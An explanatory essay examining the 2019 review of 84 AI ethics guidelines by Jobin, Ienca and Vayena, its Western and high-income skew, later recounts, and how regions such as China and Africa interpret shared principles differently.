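# Western dominance in AI ethics guidelines: the 2019 review by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena and the debate that followed

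## What did Jobin, Ienca and Vayena count, and what did they find?

In September 2019 Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena of ETH Zurich, a Swiss technical university, published *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* in the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They had collected 84 documents on how to make artificial intelligence ethical. Five principles each appeared in more than half of them: transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence (the avoidance of harm), responsibility, and privacy. The United States and the United Kingdom together supplied 34 of the documents, and no individual country in Africa or South America supplied any.

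An AI ethics guideline is a document in which an organisation says how people ought to build or use AI, usually as a list of principles. Google issued one in June 2018. The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, the Norwegian data protection authority and UNI Global Union, an international federation of trade unions, have issued others. Such documents are soft law, meaning norms that have no legal force but that their issuers hope will influence conduct. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena note that in certain fields soft law has influenced decisions roughly as much as legislation does, and they cite work on medical practice.

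Jobin, Ienca and Vayena counted 88% of the documents in their sample as published after 2016. *Artificial Intelligence* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena 2019), the preprint of the review posted in June 2019, gives a date for every document that had one. The oldest, a British research funder's set of robotics principles, is from April 2011, and only nine others are dated before 2017. Eight have no date, and the 88% figure includes them as recent, which they very probably are. Guidelines kept appearing after the review, and AlgorithmWatch's *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory*, a public list kept by a German non-profit, has 167 entries.

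Organisations publish AI ethics guidelines partly out of worry. People feared that AI would take jobs, discriminate, serve criminals or leave nobody accountable, and governments responded by appointing expert committees, among them the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group and a select committee of the British House of Lords. In *What's Next for AI Ethics, Policy, and Governance?*, Schiff, Biddle and colleagues (2020), who were reading 88 such documents, distinguish six motives. An organisation may want to do good, gain a competitive edge, plan changes of its own, or change its surroundings, for instance by adopting voluntary standards before a government imposes stricter ones. It may also want to look responsible, or to look like a leader, whether or not it is either. The last motive is sometimes open. India's strategy paper, for example, lists the countries that have already published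 one and concludes that "it is important for India to take the plunge".

Schiff and colleagues admit that they have no systematic way of telling real motives from professed ones, so their typology lists only possible motives. By 2019, according to *ethics guidelines will save us* on AI Myths, an online guide to misconceptions about AI, there was a backlash against guidelines as a ruse to avoid regulation, and the ruse was being called "AI-ethics-washing".

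If guidelines serve the interests of those who write them, it matters where the writers are. This discussion often refers to the Global North, loosely the richer and more powerful countries, and the Global South, loosely the poorer or formerly colonised ones. The labels do not follow the equator, since Australia belongs to the North and India to the South.

### The search

No central database of AI ethics guidelines existed, and academic indexes leave out such documents, which librarians call grey literature. The researchers therefore did a scoping review, a structured search that maps what exists on a subject without testing a hypothesis or pooling results. They adapted their procedure from PRISMA, a reporting standard for systematic reviews, and tested it before they began.

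They started with four existing web pages of links: a resource list by the philosopher Paula Boddington at Oxford, the roboticist Alan Winfield's blog, and two pages of the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. These yielded 68 candidates, of which 30 met the criteria. Removing three duplicates left 27.

They then searched Google for six English phrases. Three combined the abbreviation "AI" with the word "principles", "guidelines" or "ethical", and the other three were the same phrases with "artificial intelligence" spelled out. To limit personalized results, they logged out of their accounts, erased their cookies and used a private browser window. They opened the first 30 results for each phrase, 180 links in total, and found ten new documents directly and three more through articles that mentioned AI principles. In results 31 to 200 for each phrase, another 1,020 links, they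 looked only for the principles themselves and found 15 documents.

The researchers found 17 more documents through citation chaining, which means checking the documents they already had for mentions of others. They repeated this until nothing new appeared. They also monitored new publications until 23 April 2019, while the analysis was under way, and added 12. One was the European expert group's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published about two weeks before that date. The total is therefore 27 + 13 + 15 + 17 + 12 = 84.

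A document had to meet four conditions to get in:

1. It was in English, German, French, Italian or Greek.
2. An institution had issued it, public or private.
3. Its title or description referred to AI or to something close to it, such as algorithms or machine learning.
4. It expressed a normative ethical stance, which the researchers define as "a moral preference for a defined course of action".

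Jobin and colleagues explain in the preprint that the five languages were the ones they spoke, and they acknowledge in the published article that a language bias may have skewed the sample towards English. The preprint also has the full list of exclusions: legislation, official standards, books, academic and newspaper articles, blog posts, and anything by an individual author. The researchers used only the relevant parts of some long reports, such as the section on an AI code in the House of Lords report and the section on ethics and privacy in the Indian strategy paper.

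### Where the documents came from

The published article attributes 21 documents to the United States, 13 to the United Kingdom, 19 to the European Union and four to Japan. Canada, Iceland, Norway, the United Arab Emirates, India, Singapore, South Korea and Australia have one each. Of the 19 for the European Union, six come from European bodies and 13 from organisations in member states: three each in Finland, France and Germany, two in the Netherlands, and one each in Italy and Spain. One of the six bodies, the Council of Europe, is separate from the EU. The preprint has 20 for the United States and 14 for the United Kingdom, because the researchers later moved one document, by the Information Accountability Foundation, from the British count to the American one.

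That accounts for 65 documents. Three more have no location. The remaining 16 were issued by international or cross-border bodies and are not attributed to any single country. If Africa and South America are represented at all, it is in this group, since some developing countries took part in the work of such bodies. But the issuers of an international document can still come from a narrow range of places. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, one of the 16, came from seven British and American organisations, and a statement on AI in radiology came from European and North American medical societies.

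If "Western" means Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, then 57 of the 84 documents are Western, and eight come from five other countries. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena do not use the word. They write of "more economically developed countries", a somewhat different claim because it includes Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Their term also fits the list better, since India is the only country on it that clearly isn't rich.

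The figures count documents, not organisations. The AI Now Institute, a research centre in New York, appears three times with three annual reports, so it counts three times as much as India. Microsoft, IBM and Intel appear twice each. The engineers' association IEEE appears twice on the international list, with two versions of the same text. Removing these repeats would not overturn the ranking, but the American ones make the US total look broader than it is.

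The sample is more even by type of issuer. Companies issued 19 documents and government agencies 18. Adding industry alliances to the companies and intergovernmental bodies to the agencies brings the totals to 23 private and 26 public documents.

### Eleven principles

One researcher went through all 84 documents in NVivo, a program for sorting qualitative data, and tagged every relevant passage without a fixed list of labels. This produced 3,457 codes, of which 1,180 concerned ethical principles. Drawing on the ethics literature, two researchers then sorted the codes into 13 categories. They merged two of these into others that were very close in meaning, which left 11.

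| Principle | Documents (of 84) | Some of what the researchers counted under it |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | explainability, interpretability, disclosure |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | equality, absence of bias, diversity, access, redress |
| Non-maleficence | 60 | safety, security, prevention of harm |
| Responsibility | 60 | accountability, liability, acting with integrity |
| Privacy | 47 | personal or private information |
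| Beneficence | 41 | well-being, peace, the common good |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | consent, choice, self-determination |
| Trust | 28 | trust |
| Sustainability | 14 | environment, energy |
| Dignity | 13 | dignity |
| Solidarity | 6 | social security, cohesion |

No principle appears in all 84 documents. The researchers describe an emerging "convergence" on the first five because each appears in more than half. Beneficence, the promotion of good, fell two documents short of that threshold.

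Some of the categories are very wide. A document that promises unbiased data and one that demands a right of appeal both count towards the 68 for justice and fairness. A high number therefore shows that many organisations use related terms, but it is much weaker evidence that they want the same thing. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena make the same point, reporting substantive differences over what each principle means, why it matters, to whom or what it applies and how to put it into practice.

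Issuers wanted different things from transparency, the most common of the 11 principles. The European Greens wanted source code disclosed, the Royal College of Physicians in London wanted the evidence for using AI, and The Public Voice, a civil society coalition, wanted to know who was responsible for a system. Most issuers that gave a reason saw transparency as a way to reduce harm and improve AI, while some cited legal requirements or public trust, and a few connected it with democracy. To achieve transparency, data protection offices and non-profits mainly proposed audits, whereas technical solutions came mostly from companies. The choice affects outside scrutiny, because an audit gives outsiders access to a system and software that explains the system's output may not.

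Some principles also conflicted with each other, sometimes inside a single document. Jobin described one such conflict to the Swiss news agency Keystone-SDA, in an article that appears online as Naratek's *The world is divided over ethical artificial intelligence*. An issuer calls for ever larger data sets to prevent discrimination and, in the same text, for users to control their own data. She found it hard to see how anyone could do both.

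### From a count to a "power imbalance"

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena write that the underrepresentation of Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia "reveals a power imbalance in the international discourse". In their view, richer countries are shaping the debate more than others, which raises concerns about the neglect of local knowledge, cultural pluralism and global fairness. In the preprint, they wrote only that the debate "may not be happening globally in equal measures", without the phrase about power. The wording became stronger over the summer, although the country figures had changed by only one document.

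The count shows who publishes documents that a search like this one can find. Whether those publishers also hold power depends on whether guidelines go on to shape binding rules. Jobin made that connection in an interview for Science|Business' *Who should write the rules for AI?* (2019), two weeks after the review came out. "The global south is missing in the landscape", she said, and regions that have published no principles might be ignored once regulations and treaties start to appear. The result would be a "skewed principle" that the rest of the world would have to accept: "We cannot just ask everyone to take it once it's all decided." This is a reasonable worry, but in 2019 it was a prediction.

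Schiff and colleagues were more specific about what the Global South could lose. Wealthy countries write about the sectors that matter to them, such as health care, education, entertainment and finance. Research money may go to those sectors too, leaving too little for farming, tourism and basic infrastructure. Automation could also move work back to rich countries. The Indian and Mexican governments raised this fear in their own AI strategies, India for customer service staff and Mexico for factory workers.

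In their 2019 article, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena announce a "global convergence" on five principles, then report a few pages later that much of the world is missing from their sample. They only partly address this tension. A principle needed 43 documents to pass the halfway mark, and the sample has 57 Western ones, so every document from Asia and the Middle East could have left out all five principles without necessarily changing the main finding. Jobin seems to have seen the difficulty, asking in the same interview, "How would you call it global if not everyone is involved?" The convergence is best read as one among the organisations that had published guidelines by April 2019.

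Jobin, Ienca and Vayena write that a global consensus might be desirable but "should not come at the cost of obliterating cultural and moral pluralism". They call for a way to deliberate about disagreements between regions, with intergovernmental organisations as mediators (UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, took up something like that role with its 2021 Recommendation) and with pressure from below as well. Jobin told Science|Business that a possible model was the consultation that the University of Montreal and the Quebec Research Funds had begun the year before, which she praised as transparent. Her point was about the procedure, though Quebec is a slightly odd example because it is not a neglected region.

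The journalist who interviewed them thought the skew "hardly surprising", since most AI development was happening in rich countries, and pointed out that Kenya had started work on the subject. Jobin said the number of guidelines had passed 90 by then. Ienca said the review was "not a conclusion". He doubted that the work on guidelines would produce a general treaty on AI, though he could imagine agreements on single issues. He said committees had been working from general principles, with little hard data about particular AI systems, and that many people were too eager to settle the principles.

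## Was the imbalance real, or a product of the search?

The Western share of the 2019 sample depends on how one counts the documents that have no country. The 57 Western documents make up 68% of all 84, but that figure counts the 16 international documents and the three without a location as non-Western, and several of them are plainly Western. If those 19 are excluded, the share is 57 of 65, or 88%.

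High-income countries account for an even larger share, with 64 of the 65 documents, or 98%. The only exception is India's. Guidelines for AI in health care show much the same pattern, though the numbers are tiny. *AI Through Ethical Lenses* analysed eight of them, two from intergovernmental organisations and the rest from the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Both samples are better described as rich than as Western.

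### Whose document is it?

Assigning a country to a document involves judgment. Jobin and colleagues changed one label between the preprint and the article. AlgorithmWatch's inventory allows a fuller check, because it includes more than 70 of the 84 documents and labels some of them differently. The Toronto Declaration, by Access Now and Amnesty International, is international in the 2019 review and British in the inventory. Papers by the Internet Society and the Information Technology Industry Council are international in the review and American in the inventory, while DeepMind's principles are British in the review and American in the inventory. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena filed the Council of Europe's charter on AI in the courts under the European Union, but the inventory lists it as international, which is the better label.

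Some of AlgorithmWatch's own labels are odd too. It lists one paper on gender and AI twice, once as an international document under W20, a women's group attached to the G20, and once as a Swiss document under the World Wide Web Foundation. It also labels a paper from a United Nations University institute as Chinese.

None of this changes the result much. Applying AlgorithmWatch's labels to the 84 documents would move five from the international list to the United States or the United Kingdom, and would take the Council of Europe's charter off the European list. Western documents would then make up 61 of 69, still 88%.

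The larger problem with counting by the issuer's location is that location is a poor guide to who wrote a document or whom it affects. Accenture UK and PricewaterhouseCoopers UK count as British, although both belong to multinational firms. Google's principles count as American but apply to Google's products everywhere. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena do not mention this problem among their limitations.

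### What the search could miss

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena also acknowledged that a search for grey literature is harder to repeat and more open to bias than one in a scholarly database, and that Google personalises its results. They added that their choice of languages may have skewed the sample towards English, and that new guidelines may have appeared after the search. They thought the breadth of the search and their continued monitoring reduced these risks, and they still called the result "a comprehensive mapping". They did not discuss how leaving out laws and academic papers might have affected the geographic distribution of the sample.

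The review's language rule could explain a good part of the gap in Latin America, China and the Arab world, but much less of the gap in sub-Saharan Africa. The rule excluded documents in Spanish, Portuguese, Chinese and Arabic. The Google phrases were all in English, so a document in French or Italian had to turn up on an English query or reach the researchers by some other route. A country could still be included if its documents were available in English, and Japan has four entries for this reason, one of them an unofficial translation. English is an official language in Nigeria, Kenya, Ghana and South Africa, as French is in Senegal, so a guideline from any of those governments would have passed the language test.

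Google supplied only 28 of the 84 documents. A private browser window hides a user's history but not their country, so the results could still have been tailored to location. Another 27 documents came from the four web pages of links, which were maintained by two academics in England and an American non-profit and probably had biases of their own. Citation chaining then added 17 documents mentioned in those already found, so it would tend to reproduce any existing bias.

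The Beijing AI Principles very probably missed the review's cut-off date, 23 April 2019, by weeks. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence published them that year, and a blogger's notes, *Beijing's AI Principles* (2019), call them "very new" on 9 June. Language would not have kept them out, because the notes mention an official English translation, which the blogger takes as a sign that the academy wanted foreign readers. A Chinese national committee also issued the Governance Principles for Responsible AI, which *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025), a study of guidance on involving the public, dates to 2019 as well.

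### A second count, with Spanish and Portuguese

*Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) offers something close to a test of whether the 2019 review missed Latin American guidelines because of language. It reviewed 200 documents in English, French, German, Spanish and Portuguese. Most of the team worked at the Pontifical Catholic University of Rio Grande do Sul in Porto Alegre, Brazil, so they were well placed to find guidelines that a team in Zurich could not read. They found seven documents from Latin America, three of them Brazilian.

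| Origin | Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (84 documents) | Corrêa and colleagues (200 documents) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 21 (25%) | 58 (29%) |
| United Kingdom | 13 (15.5%) | 24 (12%) |
| Japan | 4 (5%) | 8 (4%) |
| China | 0 | 11 (5.5%) |
| India | 1 (1%) | 1 (0.5%) |
| Latin America | 0 | 7 (3.5%) |
| Africa | 0 | 1 (0.5%) |

The American share rose and the British share fell, but their combined share stayed at about two-fifths. The United States, Canada and Western Europe account for 132 of the 200 documents, or 66%, excluding Australia and New Zealand. The comparable share in the 2019 sample was 68%, so it barely changed even though the newer sample was more than twice as large and included two more world languages.

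This is good evidence that the language rule did not produce the imbalance, but it is only a partial test. Corrêa and colleagues began with AlgorithmWatch's 167 documents and the 90 in Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles, a database that grew out of work by Yi Zeng and two colleagues. They removed the duplicates and searched the web for more. Their example search phrases are all in English, so a guideline in Spanish could be included but was still not easy to find. Since AlgorithmWatch's inventory contains most of the 2019 sample, the second count probably does too. It also covers much the same period, with 129 of the 200 documents dating from 2017 to 2019.

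The inventory alone shows the same imbalance. Twelve of its entries are labelled with a non-Western country: four from Japan, two each from South Korea and China, and one each from India, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and South Africa. None is from Latin America. In AlgorithmWatch's own assessment of the collection, *In the realm of paper tigers*, Haas and Gießler (2020) wrote that most of the guidelines came from wealthy OECD members and that voices from the Global South were "poorly represented".

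Outsiders could submit missing guidelines, but AlgorithmWatch, the German non-profit behind the list, had no dedicated funding for the project and reports that its attempts at crowdsourcing failed. It stopped taking submissions in April 2024. The list is now an archive, last updated in April 2020, so researchers who start from it today start with the guidelines that AlgorithmWatch and its contributors knew of then.

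The two counts differ most on China. Part of the rise from none to 11 must come from the later end date, which let in documents such as the Beijing AI Principles. But the date cannot be the whole explanation, because a preprint of the same review, *Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues 2024), cites two Chinese documents from 2018, an ethical framework by the research institute of the technology company Tencent and a white paper on AI standards. Corrêa's team did not work in Chinese, so it must have used versions in other languages, and those may not have existed by April 2019. It cites the white paper in an American translation. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena may have searched before the translations appeared, or their search may have missed them. They cite Zeng's work but did not use his collection as one of their starting pages.

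Eleven is still a low number for China. Corrêa and colleagues point out that China published 102,161 papers on AI in 2019 and the United States 74,386, yet the American guidelines in their sample outnumber the Chinese ones by five to one. India, which ranked third on one index of AI activity, has a single document. The fact that rich countries do most AI development may explain Africa's absence, but it does not explain China's low count.

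Corrêa and colleagues suggest that the shortfall may come from the limited range of languages they read, the lack of representative databases, and their not knowing how to find such documents. They also fault earlier reviews for filtering by popularity. This charge is slightly unfair to Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, who had no such rule, but search rankings and citation chaining do favour documents that others already link to. These explanations are persuasive for China but weaker for Brazil, the team's home country.

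### Debate that is not in a guideline

In the preprint, Corrêa and colleagues argue that a "vibrant, unique, and culturally shaped discussion" of AI ethics exists in places they could not observe, so they do not take the low numbers to mean that other regions are ignoring the subject. They say that in Africa the discussion mostly takes forms other than guidelines, and they rely on a 2021 article by Kiemde and Kora. Kiemde and Kora reported that 17 of the African Union's 55 members had data protection and privacy laws. Mauritius had announced a national AI council and was the first African state to present an AI strategy. There was also a body of papers and reports on AI ethics in Africa.

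The 2019 review excluded most of this by design, since legislation and academic articles were out of scope. National strategies could qualify, because India's is in the sample, so Mauritius's might have qualified if the researchers had found it in time. Including laws would have put African countries on the map, but it would also have added more European ones, since every EU member is subject to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The map would have had fewer blanks, but the regional proportions might not have changed much.

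Academic writing shows what people outside the West were reading. *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?*, a study of Chinese academic articles on AI ethics, found that 110 of them, 42% of its sample, referred to a guideline. More than half of the 110 referred to European ones. The GDPR came up in 43 articles and the EU expert group's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in 40, while Chinese government guidelines came up in 28. The Three Laws of Robotics, from Isaac Asimov's science fiction, appeared in 37 articles, compared with 21 for the most cited Chinese government document.

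By excluding academic work, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena therefore missed a sizeable Chinese debate, and their map understates how active China was. But Chinese scholars were drawing heavily on European texts, which supports the idea of an imbalance in influence. The review's choice of search engine or cut-off date could not have created that imbalance.

Official documents from other regions have become much easier to find since then. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) lists Saudi Arabia's AI Ethics Principles, an Arab AI Ethics Charter, the African Union's Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy, an Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, and two guides from ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states. It does not count documents by region. There appears to be no count from 2025 or 2026 comparable to the two reviews, at least in the English-language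 literature, and none based on searches in Chinese, Arabic or African languages, so the current share of guidelines from outside the West is unknown.

A new count would also need a better rule for regional bodies. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena gave the EU its own geographic label, so a report by the European Parliament counts as European, but they listed other cross-border issuers as international. Under the same scheme, the African Union's strategy would count as international, and the total for Africa could still be zero.

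### Counting the "Global South"

Most people take away from the 2019 review that the Global South was missing, and Jobin herself put it that way in an interview. But "Global South" is a difficult category to use for counting. For *Same Stereotypes, Different Term?*, Radiya-Dixit and Christin (2025) interviewed 20 AI ethics scholars and practitioners about what the term means and why they use it. The interviewees worked in ten countries, including Brazil, Ghana, India, Namibia and the United States. All spoke English and 15 had doctorates, which the researchers admit biases the group. The researchers had also looked for people who used terms such as "decolonial" or "Global South" in their work. The interviews are therefore better evidence of what is wrong with the term than of how many people object to it. Even so, 18 of the 20 had used it in their own published material, only two of them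 in an openly critical way. Several said they needed it to get published or funded.

Radiya-Dixit and Christin found four limitations in the term "Global South". The most serious one for a statistician is that it groups together countries with very different power and technology. A South African government researcher complained that China also claims the label when it builds internet infrastructure in Africa, and said that "their Global South and our Global South is not the same". This problem affects the comparison between the two reviews. The definition that Radiya-Dixit and Christin take from the United Nations' trade and development body covers all of Asia except Israel, Japan and South Korea. By that definition, the 2019 sample has three documents from the Global South: one from India and two from the very rich states of Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The 2023 sample has at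 least 20. The share rises from under 4% to at least 10%, but more than half of the 20 are Chinese. India's count stayed at one, and Africa's rose from zero to one.

The term is also shorthand for being underdeveloped in AI and its regulation. An Ethiopian participant described a panel on which the moderator kept asking about AI policy "in Africa", as if some 54 countries had a single policy and needed help with it. Similarly, when a map of guidelines has a blank because a search found no document of a certain kind, people take it to mean that nobody there has thought about the matter. A Nigerian participant described the usual concept of privacy and data protection as something the North imposes on others. People in the South do care about privacy, this participant said, but the concern may extend to siblings, parents and neighbours.

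A related stereotype is technological illiteracy. A Brazilian participant recalled that police had used facial recognition at a New Year celebration in Copacabana and made unlawful arrests. According to the participant, the media blamed Brazilians for using the wrong database rather than blaming the technology, and said they should learn from American police departments. Explaining a missing guideline by a lack of expertise risks the same mistake, because the reason may be a lack of money or a government that prefers to pass a law.

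The remaining limitation is the picture of influence running one way, from rich countries that sell technology to poorer ones that receive it. Interviewees objected that the rich countries depend on the poorer ones for minerals and cheap labour. Money and ideas also cross borders, which complicates a count of guidelines by country. Meta, for example, has funded AI ethics research in Africa, India and Latin America. If such a project produced a guideline, a count by location would credit it to the issuer's country and leave out the funder. More guidelines issued in Africa would therefore not necessarily mean more African influence. A South African academic told the researchers that people who take such money want to keep the company happy.

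Radiya-Dixit and Christin recommend naming the particular regions, countries and communities instead of adopting a replacement term. "Majority World", which some participants preferred, lumps countries together just as badly. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena mostly named particular regions in the article itself, where they wrote of Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia. That wording is more accurate after the recount than the phrase from the interview, because the sample always included India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates.

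## Do guidelines from other regions say different things?

If African and Latin American organisations would have written much the same guidelines as everyone else, their absence from the 2019 sample is unfair to them but has little effect on the review's findings about what guidelines say. Researchers have compared regions mainly by counting keywords in their documents, and have found broad agreement. Those who read the documents closely have found more disagreement, usually over what a principle means and less often over which principles to include.

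### Counting principles by region

Nine months after the 2019 review, Ienca and Vayena compared guidelines by region for the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that then had 47 member states. *AI Ethics Guidelines* (Ienca and Vayena, 2020) divided 116 documents into three groups: 53.5 from member states, 37.5 from observer states and 25 from the rest of the world. (The halves presumably come from documents with issuers in two countries.) Mentions of privacy and of justice and fairness varied least between the groups. Documents from member states mentioned solidarity and trust more often than those in either other group, and beneficence and dignity less often.

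The method makes documents look more alike than they are. Software searched each one for words associated with the 11 principles from the 2019 review, and a single match was enough for a principle to count as present. A passing mention of privacy therefore counts the same as a whole chapter on it, or as a complaint about privacy rules. The method also could not detect differences in ideas outside the 11 principles, such as harmony. A search for "harm" that ignored word endings would even have matched "harmony" and counted it as the avoidance of harm.

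The three groups also correspond poorly to the division between Western and non-Western countries. The observer states were the United States, Canada, Japan, Mexico and the Holy See, and the United States supplied 29.5 of their 37.5 documents. Individual countries in the rest of the world supplied only 11 documents: three from China, two each from India and Singapore, and one each from South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, Australia and New Zealand. Most of that group's other documents must be international. Africa and South America again had none of their own.

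Ienca and Vayena also report that 57.9% of the documents from member states refer to promoting or protecting human rights, against 49.6% of all the others, and they conclude that European issuers address the subject more often. But by their own counts, this grouping combines observer states, where the share was 37% (14 of 37.5), with the rest of the world, where it was 68% (17 of 25). The observer-state documents are mostly American. The rest-of-the-world group, which includes the Chinese, Indian and international documents, refers to human rights more often than the member states do.

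Other keyword counts also show agreement between regions. Corrêa and colleagues found the same five leading principles in Europe and North America, while Asia's top five differed by one. *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World* (Tidjon and Khomh, 2022) examined 100 documents and websites from 29 countries and found references to privacy and human rights in material from all six continents.

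The only African document in the sample behind that last result is by Research ICT Africa, a South African institute. It calls for the protection of "individual and collective privacy rights" when data cross borders, and for Africans to define their own values for AI and align AI frameworks with them. Tidjon and Khomh coded its six recommendations as fairness, inclusiveness, safety, privacy, responsibility and human rights. Their coding left out the word "collective" and the call for African values, the most distinctive parts of the document, but they still counted the document as evidence of agreement.

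### Writing about the Global South

Keyword searches can also show whether documents mention poorer countries at all. Roche, Wall and Lewis (2022), in *Ethics and diversity in artificial intelligence policies, strategies and initiatives*, searched 463 documents for 11 groups of terms for the Global South and sustainable development, from "Africa" and "developing countries" to "sustainability". The collection, which the Council of Europe had compiled by June 2021, is broader than the 2019 sample and includes laws, academic papers and national strategies.

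A third of the documents contained none of these terms. "Global South" and its close variants appeared in 5.4%, and terms such as "developing countries" in 22%. The most common group, "sustainable" and related words, appeared in 49%, but this would include documents in which a company only promises to save electricity. Many of the two-thirds of documents with at least one match may therefore not be about poorer countries at all. Principles, guidelines and charters made up 41% of the documents with no match.

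Roche and colleagues also ranked the documents by how often the terms occurred relative to the number of different words in the text. Only 43 scored above 2%. UNESCO was the leading source of these, followed by the United States and Germany, and none were British. The formula favours long documents, because a text keeps repeating its main terms as it grows but adds fewer and fewer new words. This may partly explain UNESCO's lead, though an agency with a worldwide membership also has obvious reasons to write about development.

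Roche and colleagues conclude that voices from the Global South are largely absent, but their search shows only that the documents rarely discuss the Global South. A think tank in Washington can write a chapter on Africa without consulting anyone in Africa, and a guideline for Kenyan hospitals might never use the phrase "Global South". To find out whether those voices are absent, someone would have to check who wrote each document.

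### Same names, different meanings

In *Non-western AI ethics guidelines* (2023), the philosopher Soraj Hongladarom of Chulalongkorn University in Bangkok and Jerd Bandasak surveyed the non-Western guidelines available in English or Thai. They call the cultural elements in these guidelines "superficially universal". The drafters use the language of Western guidelines, but the texts have unusual features on closer reading. Many include the instruction "Be ethical" without specifying what that involves. The drafters may have relied on a moral tradition that their readers already shared, or they may just have been vague.

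Sometimes the principles themselves differ. In Buddhistdoor's *How Buddhist Principles Can Help Shape a More Ethical AI*, Hongladarom points out that the first principle in Thailand's national guideline is that AI must increase the country's economic competitiveness, and that one Chinese guideline includes harmony. Hongladarom wonders how competitiveness could be an ethical principle, then explains that economic development has dominated Thai official language for decades. The competitiveness principle therefore sounds more like a ministry's habit than a Thai moral tradition. According to the Vietnamese news site VietnamPlus, the ministry developed the guideline with Mahidol University and Microsoft Thailand, so a subsidiary of an American company worked on one of the least Western-looking lists of principles.

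China and the European Union differ mostly in how they interpret the principles in their guidelines. *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* (Fung and Etienne, 2021) compares the EU expert group's seven requirements with the eight principles that a Chinese national committee issued in 2019. Both texts cover fairness, privacy, safety and transparency.

| | EU expert group | Chinese national committee |
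|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Protect people from discrimination, for example by gender, ethnicity or disability | Upgrade all industries, reduce regional disparities, prevent data monopolies |
| Privacy | Protect personal data from companies and from the state | Protect personal data from companies and malicious actors, while the state keeps full access |
| Transparency | Processes must be transparent | Developers should keep improving transparency |
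| Bias | AI must be fair | Developers should eliminate prejudice "as much as possible" |

As Fung and Etienne read them, the European principle protects citizens against police access to their personal data, and the Chinese one does not. A keyword search would miss this difference and show agreement on every row. The European text also demands more, because it sets conditions that a system has to meet, while the Chinese text describes goals to work toward.

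A few Chinese principles have no obvious European counterpart. In *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (2019), Daly, Hagendorff and colleagues single out "agile governance", the idea that authorities should resolve problems as they arise because legislation is too slow. The EU experts also wrote about agile policy-making, but in connection with supervised trials of new technology, and did not make it a principle.

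Fung and Etienne attribute the contrast to culture. They argue that Confucian tradition encourages trust in the heads of state and family, while the Enlightenment and the memory of totalitarian rule made Europeans wary of the state. They compare state access to data with Chinese parents' routine access to their children's personal information. But they also mention Japan, which has a similar Buddhist and Confucian heritage but where people trust their government less than Germans trust theirs. The privacy rule also has a simpler explanation. China's science ministry set up the committee, and such a committee is unlikely to restrict the government's access to data.

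### Explainability under ubuntu

Ubuntu is a southern African ethic in which a person becomes a person through relations with others. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz, whose talk on the subject appears in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, builds a moral theory from it in which people should seek harmonious relationships. These relationships combine identity (roughly, thinking of oneself as part of a "we") and solidarity (acting for each other's good).

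Suppose a hospital's AI system recommends against operating on a patient and nobody can say why. Under almost every guideline, the system should be explainable. On an individualist reading, the hospital owes the explanation to the patient. Gwagwa, Kazim and Hilliard (2022), in *The role of the African value of Ubuntu in global AI inclusion*, describe the usual Western principle as respect for an individual who decides without undue coercion. On this reading, the explanation is adequate if the patient understands the recommendation well enough to accept or refuse it. Relatives can listen if the patient agrees.

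On an ubuntu reading, the patient decides with others. Gwagwa and colleagues quote an account of autonomy in which the community helps a person use their abilities and their knowledge of their social relations "to choose freely the requisite goods for achieving one's life plan". The explanation then has to make sense to the relatives who help decide, and address what the decision means for them, for instance if the patient supports the household or if their religion has a view on the treatment.

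*Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) describes how the philosopher Cornelius Ewuoso analyzes this kind of case. Ewuoso argues that an opaque system leaves doctor and patient without knowledge they need, makes it unclear who is responsible, and prevents an informed decision. Where communal or religious values matter, these problems damage trust between the people involved. Ewuoso considers explainability necessary but not sufficient. The paper adds that developers should let communities take part and should document whom they consulted and how they built those people's values into the system. A chart of the factors behind the recommendation might be enough under the individualist reading, but it would not meet these requirements.

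The two readings would conflict most clearly if the patient wanted to keep the diagnosis from the family. On the individualist reading, the patient decides. The case is harder on the ubuntu reading, although the words "choose freely" suggest that the patient still decides. In many other cases the practical difference is small, since European doctors also talk to families.

Metz finds that ubuntu often supports the same intuitions as Western theories for different reasons. Under ubuntu, for example, you should save your mother before a stranger because of your long communal tie with her. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* also presents an ubuntu argument against digital surveillance, on the grounds that it strips people of dignity by removing their privacy and cuts them off from each other by reducing them to data points. A European privacy lawyer could accept that conclusion but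 base it on individual rights instead. Gwagwa and colleagues concede that communitarian ethics is not unique to Africa and that ubuntu resembles the golden rule.

### Borrowed texts

Academics have produced most of the work on ubuntu and AI, and official African documents may not follow it. *Decolonizing the governance of artificial intelligence in Africa* (Effoduh, 2026) examines the African Union's Continental AI Strategy and national initiatives. It describes them as "normative mimicry", in which drafters translated foreign models into African settings but adapted them little to local knowledge and legal traditions.

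Some guidelines from other regions openly borrow from Western ones. *แนวปฏิบัติจริยธรรมด้านปัญญาประดิษฐ์* (2024), the AI ethics guideline of Thailand's national science and technology agency (NSTDA), states that it relied on the EU expert group's guidelines and on the Thai national guideline. Lists of principles elsewhere in Southeast Asia look similar too. One framework in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison of voluntary AI ethics frameworks in SEA* (2025) has seven principles: transparency and explainability, fairness, safety, human-centricity, privacy, accountability and robustness.

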